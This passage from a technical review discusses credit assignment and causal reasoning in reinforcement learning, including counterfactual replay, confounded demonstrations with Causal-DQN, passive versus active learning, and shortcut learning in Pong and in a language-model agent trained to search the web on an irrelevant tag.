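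The choice changes the causal credits of Li and colleagues. Their replay reuses the recorded random outcomes as long as the state and action match the recording, and draws new ones once they differ. If the coin is tossed after the last action, replaying the episode with a different last action therefore means tossing it again. In the two-action version, the useless last action then gets a credit of 0.19 after a lucky win and −0.19 after a loss. The credit still averages zero, but it is no longer zero in each episode.

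The rule also matters for Key-to-Door. If each apple's reward is drawn at random when the agent eats it, replacing the action of taking the key changes the state for the rest of the episode, so the replay redraws every apple's reward and the noise returns. If the episode instead sets the rewards at the start, as part of the state, the replay preserves them. Kim and colleagues' method reuses the random draw recorded at the same step even when the states differ.

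This ambiguity does little harm to training, because an agent can learn the right policy even from counterfactuals that are wrong about what would have happened. Kim and colleagues prove that their updates are correct on average for any set of counterfactuals that fits the true probabilities, as long as the randomness at each step is independent. They confirmed this in RiverSwim, a task in which an agent swims against a current. Agents trained with several sets of counterfactuals that disagreed about individual cases ended with almost the same return.

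Mesnard and colleagues show that ordinary experience can be enough to determine the average return another action would have brought in episodes with the same summary Φ. This holds if Φ is independent of the action given the state, and if that independence follows from the causal graph rather than a numerical coincidence. The average does not establish what another action would have brought in a single episode.

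### Remembering the key and crediting it

An agent may fail at Key-to-Door because it can't remember whether it took the key, or because it can't work out that taking the key led to the reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates these two problems. It defines memory length as how far back an agent must look to predict or act correctly, and credit length as the smallest number of future steps after which the best action has earned more than any alternative.

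One pair of tasks uses a long corridor that ends in a choice between two goals. A sign shows which goal gives a reward. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign and must remember it until the end, but every wrong step along the corridor brings an immediate penalty. The memory length is the whole episode and the credit length is 1. In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start. The agent has to step away from the goals to read it, and that step increases the reward only at the end, so the credit length is also the whole episode.

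The study compared agents built on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with agents built on LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time. Both used temporal-difference learning.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Passive corridor | succeeded up to 1,500 steps | began to fail at 250 |
| Active corridor | failed at 250 | failed at 250 |

The transformers that failed in the active corridor could remember a sign for much longer than 250 steps, and they reached the end of the corridor, but they had not learned that reading the sign was worth a detour. On Key-to-Door, both kinds of agent also struggled once the credit length reached 250. Transformers had an advantage at around 100 steps, and adding layers helped at that range but not over longer delays.

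The networks had at most four layers, so their exact limits are weak evidence about larger models. But the result makes sense, because a transformer gives the agent access to its past without changing how the learning rule assigns credit. In Key-to-Door, for example, an agent can follow the best policy with very little memory, by always taking the key and always going to the door. It needs to remember the key only to learn why the door sometimes gives a reward.

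### Tokens and tool calls

A language model in training has a similar problem. It writes an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is an action. An agent built on such a model may also call tools, for example to search the web or run code. Often the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. Suppose two of four answers pass a test and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing answers score +1 and the failing ones −1. The basic method gives every token in an answer that answer's score. If both passing answers happened to include a pointless web search, the search gets as much credit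 as the line of code that fixed the bug. This error averages out over many answers, as the apples do in Key-to-Door.

Tools also add luck, since a search might return a useful page for one answer and time out for another. Kim and colleagues note that giving every answer the same prompt doesn't remove differences in luck. They suggest that their method could extend to GRPO, but they have not tried it.

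An experimenter could replay an answer with one call changed if the tool can be returned to its earlier state. That is possible for a program in a sealed test environment, but not for a live website or a customer. Even with complete logs, it may be unclear what to hold fixed in the replay. If a search timed out because the server was overloaded, a different query would probably have timed out too, but if the query itself caused the timeout, a different one might have worked. When the log records only the timeout, the experimenter can't tell which happened, or how much to blame the model's choice of query.

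## Learning by acting and learning from another agent's records

The agents in the delayed-reward experiments chose their own actions. An agent that learns from another agent's records may make a kind of mistake that they could not, as in the example of the useless dispenser's logs. Researchers disagree about whether this difference makes trial-and-error learning inherently causal.

### A dispute over what the algorithms learn

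Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an online agent, which learns from its own interactions with the environment, learns what causes reward. Such an agent has access to everything that influenced its choices, so no unseen factor can both influence its choice of action and raise the reward. The average reward it observes after an action is therefore the effect of taking that action.

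Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*, look at the algorithms instead of the data. In their view, the standard algorithms use only associations, and describing the agent's actions as interventions doesn't put interventions into the mathematics. They compare association and causation to addition and multiplication of whole numbers, where equations in one operation can't be solved using the rules for the other. Associations also have no direction, whereas a cause comes before its effect. They suggest replacing P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, do(a)) in the value equations.

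For an agent that meets Schulte and Poupart's conditions, that change would make no difference, because the two probabilities are equal. The data also have a temporal order, since each reward arrives after the action. But Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina are right that the learning rule includes no check on where the data came from, so Q-learning applies the same update to the operator's logs as to the agent's own experience.

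Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) offer a third view in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they suggest that reinforcement learning might count as "a very specific and narrow form of causal learning". It is causal because it links an agent's interventions to their outcomes, but narrow because the agent usually learns only about its own actions and the rewards that follow, and learns about the environment only to earn more reward.

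Yiu and colleagues also explain that an ordinary action counts as an ideal intervention only when the variables under study do not cause it and it affects the outcome only through the variable it sets. Suppose an agent has to pass a motion sensor on its way to a button, and the sensor releases food. The agent will correctly learn that trips to the button bring food, even if the button itself does nothing.

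### When averages equal effects

Schulte and Poupart's result is that

P(R | o, a) = P(R | o, do(a))

if o, the information the learner takes into account, includes every cause of the action that could also affect the reward, and the reward comes after the action. The agent must also have tried action a often enough in situation o to estimate the average. Random exploration does no harm, because the random number that picks an action has no other influence on the reward. Old experience in a replay buffer also qualifies if the agent's earlier versions saw the same kind of observations.

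Records from another agent can also meet the condition. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning from games between human masters. Both the players and the program could see the whole board.

Online learning does not by itself prevent misleading value estimates. Suppose an agent glimpses whether the dispenser is armed and presses accordingly, but its value function takes only a later picture of the button as input. The agent could then learn from its own experience the same misleading value for a press, 0.72, as in the operator's logs. Schulte and Poupart avoid this by including the agent's beliefs about hidden facts in the information it uses to estimate values.

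They use a player near a goal to illustrate the problem. Half the players are healthy, and only healthy players shoot. A healthy player's shot goes in if the goalkeeper is unfit, which is half the time. An injured player never scores. A coach has records of positions, shots and goals, but not of the players' health.

| Question about players near the goal | Chance of a goal |
|---|---|
| How often did recorded shots go in? | 1/2 |
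| What if every player had to shoot? | 1/4 |
| What if those who held back had shot? | 0 |

The coach would overestimate the value of shooting by a factor of two. The error carries over to plans with several steps. If a player near the goal shoots half the time, and otherwise has a 1/2 chance of keeping the ball and trying again, the coach would estimate 1/3 of a goal per attack from the records, when the true figure is 1/6. A player who learned from their own shots and knew their own health would not make this mistake.

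### Two networks and one stream of experience

Learning from records can fail even when the records are complete. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) based their design on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein. Held and Hein linked pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

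In the computer version, an active agent plays an Atari game and a passive agent learns from the same experiences in the same order. Both use Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the action values. The two networks start from different random weights.

The passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent across 57 games. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some action values, and the errors grew as training went on.

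Ostrovski and colleagues also tried an easier starting point. They trained an agent, froze it, and used it to generate data for an identical copy that continued to learn. The copy already played well and was learning from play just like its own, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

They attribute the passive agent's poor play to actions that are rare in its training data. Suppose the active agent moves at random one time in 100 and the game has 18 possible moves. Any given inferior move then appears about once in every 1,800 visits to a situation, so the passive network estimates its value largely from other experience. If the estimate is too high, the passive agent will make that move when it plays. An active agent with the same false estimate would try the move, get a poor result and correct the estimate. The passive agent can't do this because its own mistakes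 aren't added to its training data. Those mistakes also lead it into unfamiliar situations, where its estimates may be even worse.

The controls support this explanation:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It learns from the active agent's value estimates | overestimation disappears, but it still fails in most games tested |
| Active agent makes more random moves | gap shrinks substantially |
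| Game sometimes repeats the previous move by chance | little change |
| Passive agent uses a larger store of experience | performance declines more slowly |
| Passive agent trains more on the same data | performance gets worse |
| 10–20% of its data comes from its own play | gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data comes from its own play | gap disappears |

The first control tests whether the passive agent's errors compound because Q-learning uses its own estimates to set its targets. This compounding made the overestimation worse but was not the main cause of failure. The frozen agent's copy failed even when it learned only to predict the returns in the data. It predicted them well but still overestimated the value of some rare moves.

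This problem differs from the dispenser problem, although practice would solve both. The passive agent sees the same screens as the active agent, which chooses its moves using only those screens and random numbers. There is therefore no hidden common cause, and the average result of a move in the data is its true effect. With a separate table entry for every situation and move, and enough examples of each, the passive agent could learn the correct values, whereas more records would not help with the useless button.

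A world model doesn't remove the difficulty. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks and found that passive agents commonly performed worse than active ones. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The typical place on its final route had appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 37 times for the typical place on the route of a passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. Passive agents often did worse even when given the active agent's world model throughout training, so the policy also contributed to the problem.

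Exploratory data reduced the gap between agents that learned from records and agents that acted, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance. One agent trained on recorded data caught up with the active agent after adding its own interactions, which amounted to 6 percent of the recorded data.

People can also learn less from watching than from acting. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked adults to find out which of four objects switched on a machine. When the machine needed all of the right objects together, 69 percent of those who chose their own tests identified the exact set, compared with 45 percent of yoked partners who watched the same tests with nothing hidden from them.

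In a third group, people proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead, and only 12 percent succeeded. This result is weaker evidence about the value of acting, because feedback from a test other than the one a person proposed can mislead them.

### Records from a player who saw more

Confounding requires the demonstrator to know something the learner doesn't. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) created this situation in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* by hiding parts of the screen from the learners in 12 Atari games. A skilled agent saw the full screen as it played. The learners received its moves and scores but saw only the masked screen.

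In the table-tennis game Pong, the mask covered the opponent's paddle, which ordinary agents often track, although they can win without doing so. The demonstrator tended to aim for the centre only when the opponent was in a corner and couldn't return the ball, so shots to the centre look better in the records than they are.

The study's method, Causal-DQN, doesn't try to recover the true value of each action. It estimates a lower bound L, the least the action could be worth given the records:

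L(s, a) = P(a | s) × [average of r + γ max L(s′, a′)] + P(not a | s) × [lowest reward + γ × worst next value]

The first part covers the occasions when the demonstrator took action a, so the records show what followed. The second covers the occasions when it took a different action. The records don't show what a would have led to then, so the method assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next situation. In practice, the agent uses each recorded action to update its estimate for that action, as in ordinary Q-learning, and to move its estimates for all other actions towards the worst case. It approximates the worst next situation by sampling many situations and taking the lowest value.

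The dispenser shows what such a bound can achieve. The operator pressed in half of the rounds, and the lowest reward is 0:

L(press) = 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.36

L(no press) = 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.04

Both lower bounds are correct, since each action's true value is 0.4. Assuming the best case instead gives upper bounds of 0.86 and 0.54. The two ranges overlap, so the logs aren't enough to determine which action is better. But an agent that chooses the action with the highest lower bound will still press the useless button.

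In the medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the same rule gives a lower bound of 0 for treatment A and 0.2 for treatment B, so the agent would again choose B, the worse treatment. The bound guarantees a minimum result, but the agent may still rank the wrong action higher.

In the Atari games, the method did very well. These are average scores over five training runs of a million steps each:

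| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN, own play | DQN, records | Causal-DQN, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
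| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
| RoadRunner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04. Ordinary DQN averaged 0.10 when it learned from the same kind of records and 0.13 when it learned from its own play. DQN with a memory did no better, averaging 0.09 when it learned from the records.

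Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, although it saw less of the screen. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant parts of the picture. In Gopher, for example, the demonstrator followed the animal's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnel, so it waited near the centre and moved when the gopher started to dig its way out, which worked better.

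It is less clear how much of the improvement came from dealing with confounding. The DQN agent that learned from its own play had no demonstrator to mislead it, yet did almost as badly as the one that learned from records. Li and colleagues report that it usually starts to improve only after 3 million steps, so a million steps was too short to test ordinary DQN on these masked games.

DQN also faced the same problem with rare moves as the passive agents in the tandem study. Causal-DQN assigns low values to moves that the demonstrator seldom made, which would help even if the records were complete. No other agent in the 12-game comparison did this without also using the causal bound. A useful control would be to train DQN and Causal-DQN on the same demonstrations with the full screen visible. If Causal-DQN's lead were just as large, confounding could not explain it.

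*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends this approach to continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force of a motor. It also creates confounding by masking observations.

### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

An agent can also learn from records how to find out about causes for itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert's actions. The agents did not act during training or learn from reward.

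In the simplest task, a randomly drawn causal graph linked five variables, labeled A to E. The expert set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change.

In the training examples, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test systems, E depended most strongly on a path through D. The agent therefore had to discover an effect that it had never seen in training. After running five experiments of its own, it earned close to the best possible reward.

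An agent could also earn some reward on this task with simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment gave the highest value of E or picking the variable that had changed E the most. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with these two rules and with two based on correlations. The choices matched the best causal strategy more closely than any of the four. Further tests showed that the agent had to intervene in the new system, not just watch it.

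The agent could also choose which experiments to run. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test each of those five once and ignore the rest. It did this even when the cue marked a combination of variables that never appeared in training.

This is consistent with the lesson of the dispenser logs. The expert's experiments followed a set order instead of depending on hidden information, so the records showed the effects of real interventions. The agent also learned from the records only a procedure for finding out whether D affects E, which it then applied to the new system.

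### What explanations add

A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determined the reward, and the agent had to pick the object that was unique in that feature. The agent first had three trials with a magic wand that could change an object's features. For example, the agent could give an object a unique shape, pick that object and see whether it earned a reward. In the final trial, the agent had no wand, and each object was unique in a different way.

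Agents learned this strategy from records and could apply it to new combinations of features. They also handled harder starting arrangements than those in training. During training, they had to predict both the expert's actions and written explanations of the results, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature. Without the explanations, they learned and generalized less readily.

Explanations mattered even more when the records were ambiguous. In another set of examples, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on texture explanations chose the one with the unique texture. Since the agents followed whichever explanation they received, a false one would presumably have misled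 them just as effectively.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next word. They described the task in words and gave the model four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could experiment and find the answer when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well for the first two features, so the result shows what the model could do with a strong prompt rather than how it would usually behave.

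They expect agents that also learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies than agents that learn only passively. Their causal graphs were small and had no loops, and each agent had the right number of inputs and actions for its task. There were also enough expert examples that no agent had to see the same episode twice. Whether the approach would work without these advantages is an open question.

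## Agents that respond to an irrelevant cue

In some of the experiments with written explanations, agents could not tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Ordinary training often contains the same ambiguity by accident. An agent may then rely on a feature that was correlated with success in training but does not cause it. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In the platform game CoinRun, the coin stood at the end of every training level. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) cite this example in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and they found a similar shortcut in Pong, a video game routinely used to test new algorithms.

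### Following the wrong paddle

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down and scores a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. An agent's result is its points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. To return the ball, the agent has to move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive.

The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so its paddle also shows roughly where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and measured a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights. Suppose the ball's height is spread evenly over a range of 156 pixels, which gives a standard deviation of 45. Somebody who could see only the opponent's paddle would then typically misjudge the ball's height by

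45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so guessing the ball's position from the opponent's paddle is usually accurate enough. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

The opponent's paddle moves in response to the ball. Once the ball is heading toward the agent, moving that paddle would not change where the ball arrives.

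### How the shortcut came to light

Delfosse and colleagues found the problem because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions and colours, then calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns by PPO to choose moves based on this information. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. The tree showed that the Pong agent used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

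They then tested both this kind of agent and ordinary PPO agents that learn from the picture against an opponent that was invisible but still playing. Both kinds fell to about the level of random play. In another version, the opponent stayed visible but, after returning the ball, stopped moving until the agent hit it back.

The version with the stopped opponent is the better test. Hiding the opponent produces a picture that the network has never seen, and a network can fail on an unfamiliar picture for many reasons. Stopping the opponent leaves every object looking as it did in training. It breaks the link between paddle and ball just when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. (The combinations of positions are still new to the agent, so the test isn't perfect.)

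Researchers could already check what an agent responds to with an importance map, or saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that affect its decision. Maps of the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, but they didn't show that the agents were using the opponent to find the ball. The maps looked sensible because a good player watches the ball to hit it and the opponent to shoot past it.

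Such maps can expose a shortcut when the misleading cue has no legitimate use. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed. They trained some networks to copy an expert player, with dots at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's move. For control networks, the dots were random. All the networks played at human level or better, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

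The maps differed clearly between the two kinds of agent. Of 31 students who watched videos of both kinds playing, 48 percent at first thought the agent that used the dots had the more robust strategy, but only 26 percent thought so after seeing the maps.

Greydanus and colleagues also examined a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time. Blurring the ball as it approached made little difference to the agent's choice of action. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. That would be a different shortcut from following the opponent's paddle.

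### Easier games and lower scores

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, made altered versions of 16 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. They compared PPO agents with people who had practised the original games. Some of the average scores were these:

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO trained on changed game | People, original | People, changed |
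|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks don't move | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

Random play scored −20.1 against the stopped opponent in Pong, so the PPO agents still returned some balls.

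A lower score in a modified game doesn't always mean that the agent relied on an irrelevant cue. In the original Kangaroo, an agent scores more points by punching monkeys than by climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo, so removing the monkeys takes away its main source of points. Even PPO agents trained without monkeys scored 0, because they never found the reward for climbing. In Boxing, the modified version was harder for people too.

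Changing the cars' colour in Freeway is a cleaner test, because colour has no effect on how a car moves. PPO's score fell by about a fifth. Human players improved, though practice may explain part of that, since cars of one colour are no easier to avoid.

In May 2025, the same group published a wider test. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six algorithms that learn from pixels on simplified versions of 17 games, and had people play 15 of them. Here are some of the results for Pong with an opponent that stops:

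| Player | Original game | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |

IMPALA barely changed in Pong, but it lost more than half of its score in 10 of 15 games.

The people lost heavily in both versions of Pong, and DQN and PPO were only about three points behind them even after the agents' scores collapsed. The relevant comparison is therefore how each group's scores changed. A stopped opponent should be easier to beat, and people did slightly better against it, while DQN and PPO went from winning easily to losing badly. The paper's title overstates this result, since the networks had learned one game at a time from scratch, whereas people start with years of experience of balls and bats.

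### Does the reward favour the ball?

One could reply that the agents did not fail, because they learned a good policy for the game they trained on. In that game the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so the reward did not favor tracking the ball over tracking the paddle.

The scores largely support this. Delfosse and colleagues' agents averaged 17.2 on ordinary Pong with the full list of objects, and 17.5 when the list left out the opponent and features such as colour. An agent that tracks the ball therefore earns about the same reward as one that tracks the opponent's paddle, so training does not favour one over the other. The agents without access to the opponent's position could also play when the opponent was invisible, as could the best learner in the confounded version of Pong.

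PPO scored 18.1 after training against the stopped opponent, so the algorithm can learn to play without the shortcut when the shortcut doesn't work.

The reply explains why an agent *may* use the paddle, but not why it does. IMPALA's small drop suggests it relied on the paddle much less than DQN and PPO did, although it learned from the same game. When two features predict reward equally well, something else must determine which one the agent uses, such as the network's design, the learning algorithm or chance.

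A fall in score is evidence about what the agent learned, although the agent's defenders are right that it is not evidence of poor learning on the original game. Anyone who wants the agent to return the ball in a new setting needs to know that it will fail if the opponent behaves differently.

Giving a Pong agent a list of objects doesn't help much, because the list includes both the paddle and the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that the two differ in their causal role. They built a tool that uses a game's memory to find equations that explain how each object moves. In Pong, its equations for the ball were correct, but its equation for the opponent set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above.

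The tool selected the wrong equation because it was simpler and fitted nearly all of the data. Dillies and colleagues suggest letting the tool change the ball's speed and check whether the rule for the opponent's movement still holds. Even a program designed to find causal rules can learn a shortcut from observation, and an intervention can correct it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric* (2025) reports that masking the image so that the agent sees mainly objects reduced reliance on the Pong shortcut, without requiring a full list of the objects' properties. This is a little surprising, because the opponent's paddle is an object and presumably remained visible.

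### A tag that triggers a web search

The Pong shortcut was an accident of the game's design. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut for a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical problems. Searching generally helps with the factual questions, and code with the mathematics. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

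In each training run, the researchers attached one of three tags to all the factual questions and none of the mathematical problems. The tags were a string that looked like an entry number from a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of markers. None of them affects whether a question needs a search.

The researchers then gave the trained model mathematical problems in two versions, with and without the tag. Because the problem stays the same and the experimenter sets the tag, the difference in search rates is the tag's effect:

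P(search | do(tag)) − P(search | do(no tag))

They used new problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and school-level word problems from GSM8K, which the model had not seen in training.

| Tag | Test problems | Search rate with tag | Without tag | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 |
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 |
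| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 |
| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 |

Adding a tag raised the search rate by at most 0.4 points before training, and by at most 1.8 points after training on the same questions without tags. The habit therefore came from training with the tag. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

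### Why the code tags had little effect

In other runs, the researchers instead marked the mathematical problems with programming-related tags, such as a notebook cell header or the opening line of a Python script. They tested whether these tags made the model run needless code on factual questions. On questions like those in training, the change in needless code use ranged from −0.3 to 5.2 points. The 5.2-point rise is little evidence that training with the tag had an effect, because the same tag produced a 4.1-point rise in a model trained without it.

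Yang and colleagues think the difference arose because the model learned to search but improved little at mathematics. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 percent on factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 percent on mathematical problems. They think the model associates a tag with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well.

The code tags might also have failed because of what they looked like. To check this, the researchers swapped the tags:

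| Tag | Attached in training to | Largest rise in needless tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Search-related | factual questions | 39.2 points (searches) |
| Code-related | factual questions | 3.5 points (searches) |
| Search-related | mathematical problems | 2.2 points (code) |

When the factual questions carried code tags, the model still learned to search, but the tags did little to trigger searches. So a tag's meaning also matters. A label that resembles a web index is irrelevant to a math problem, but a language model has probably seen similar labels near web pages, and training may have strengthened that existing connection.

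The experiment did not include a code-related tag on problems where the model was successfully learning to use code, so the results can't show whether code tags are weak cues in general. The pattern may also depend on improvement during training rather than competence, since the model already solved about 90 percent of the GSM8K problems before this training.

### Why rewarding the final answer leaves the habit in place

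During training, the tag never appeared on a mathematical problem, so a model that searched in response to the tag behaved the same way and earned the same reward as one that searched in response to factual questions. A needless search on a tagged mathematical problem would have revealed the difference. Training in Pong had a similar gap, because the opponent never stopped moving.

Even if the model had met tagged mathematical problems, rewarding only the final answer might not have discouraged the searches. Yang and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer to question x as

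P(correct | x) = Σ P(tool | x) × P(correct | x, tool)

where the sum runs over the tools the model might choose. If the model is right 84 percent of the time whether it searches or not, the total is 84 percent no matter how often it searches. The model can make a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

This is close to what happened with the web-index tag on GSM8K. The tag raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4 to 83.0 percent. The answer-format tag did more harm, lowering accuracy from 93.4 to 81.6 percent. A reward for correct answers could in principle have reduced that loss.

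Suppose GRPO compares eight answers to a tagged problem, four of which used a search, and all eight are right. Each earns a reward of 1 and so scores 0 relative to the group. Training therefore has no effect on the searches, and the habit persists, as does the useless walk to the corner in *Invest*.

Mixing up the training data can prevent the habit from forming. Yang and colleagues varied the share of answer-format tags that appeared on factual questions, with the rest on mathematical problems:

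| Tags on factual questions | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The sudden drop between 80 and 70 percent comes from one tag and one training run at each level, so it may not be a real threshold.

### A penalty for needless searches

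The researchers also tried lowering the reward by 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified a call as unnecessary if a competent model would not need that tool to answer the question. In the example with eight correct answers, the four with a search now earn 0.5 and the other four earn 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the answers with a search score −1 and the others score +1. Training can now discourage the search even when the answer is right.

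This removed the effect almost completely. The search rate on GSM8K was 0.2 percent both with and without the web-index tag, and the model answered 92.8 percent of the tagged problems correctly.

It is less clear what the model learned instead. The tag still never appeared on a mathematical problem in training, so the penalty could not directly teach the model to ignore it there. The penalty might have made the model consider whether a search was necessary, or just search less often in general. Knowing how often the corrected model searched on factual questions would help distinguish these possibilities, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

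The model may plausibly have learned to avoid searching in general. Training without the penalty raised accuracy on factual questions by about 30 percentage points. If searching produced all of that gain, a search added about 0.3 to expected reward, less than the 0.5 penalty for a search judged unnecessary. Under a strict judge, a model could therefore earn more reward by skipping searches that helped.

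### The cue and the effect of the action

Changing a cue shows which input drives an action, but not whether the agent also represents what the action does. One Pong agent might move by reflex towards the height of the opponent's paddle. Another might accurately model how its controls move its paddle and how the ball bounces, but estimate the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. Both would miss the ball if the opponent's paddle stopped moving.

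An experimenter could tell the two agents apart by reversing their controls and leaving the opponent unchanged. Both agents would go the wrong way at first. The agent with a world model could adjust as soon as it had learned what each control now does, but the reflexive agent would have to relearn its response to every position.

The language model might likewise search on a tagged problem because it expects the results to help, or because the tag triggers the search regardless of what it expects. An experimenter could test this by keeping the tag but making every search return a blank page for several questions in the same conversation. If the model searches because it expects useful results, it should soon stop. If it keeps searching, the tag is probably triggering the search directly, although the model might still be able to describe correctly what a search does.

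## Networks rewarded for answering causal questions

In training, the Pong agents lost no reward by following the wrong paddle, and the language model lost none by searching the web because of a tag. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a task where such mistakes reduce reward. In every episode, a neural network was given a new system of connected variables. It had four steps to find out how the system worked, and then had to pick the variable that would be highest after an intervention.

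### Learning within an episode

Meta-reinforcement learning nests one kind of learning inside another. In the outer loop, an ordinary reward-based method slowly adjusts the network's weights over many episodes, each with a different problem. The network receives its last action and reward along with each new observation. In the inner loop, it uses its memory to learn about the current problem while its weights stay fixed.

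Suppose an agent faces two buttons, and only one, chosen at random at the start of each episode, gives a reward. No fixed preference for a button can succeed more than half the time. A network does better if it tries one button, stays with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches. Training favours weights that carry out this rule, even though nobody programmed it.

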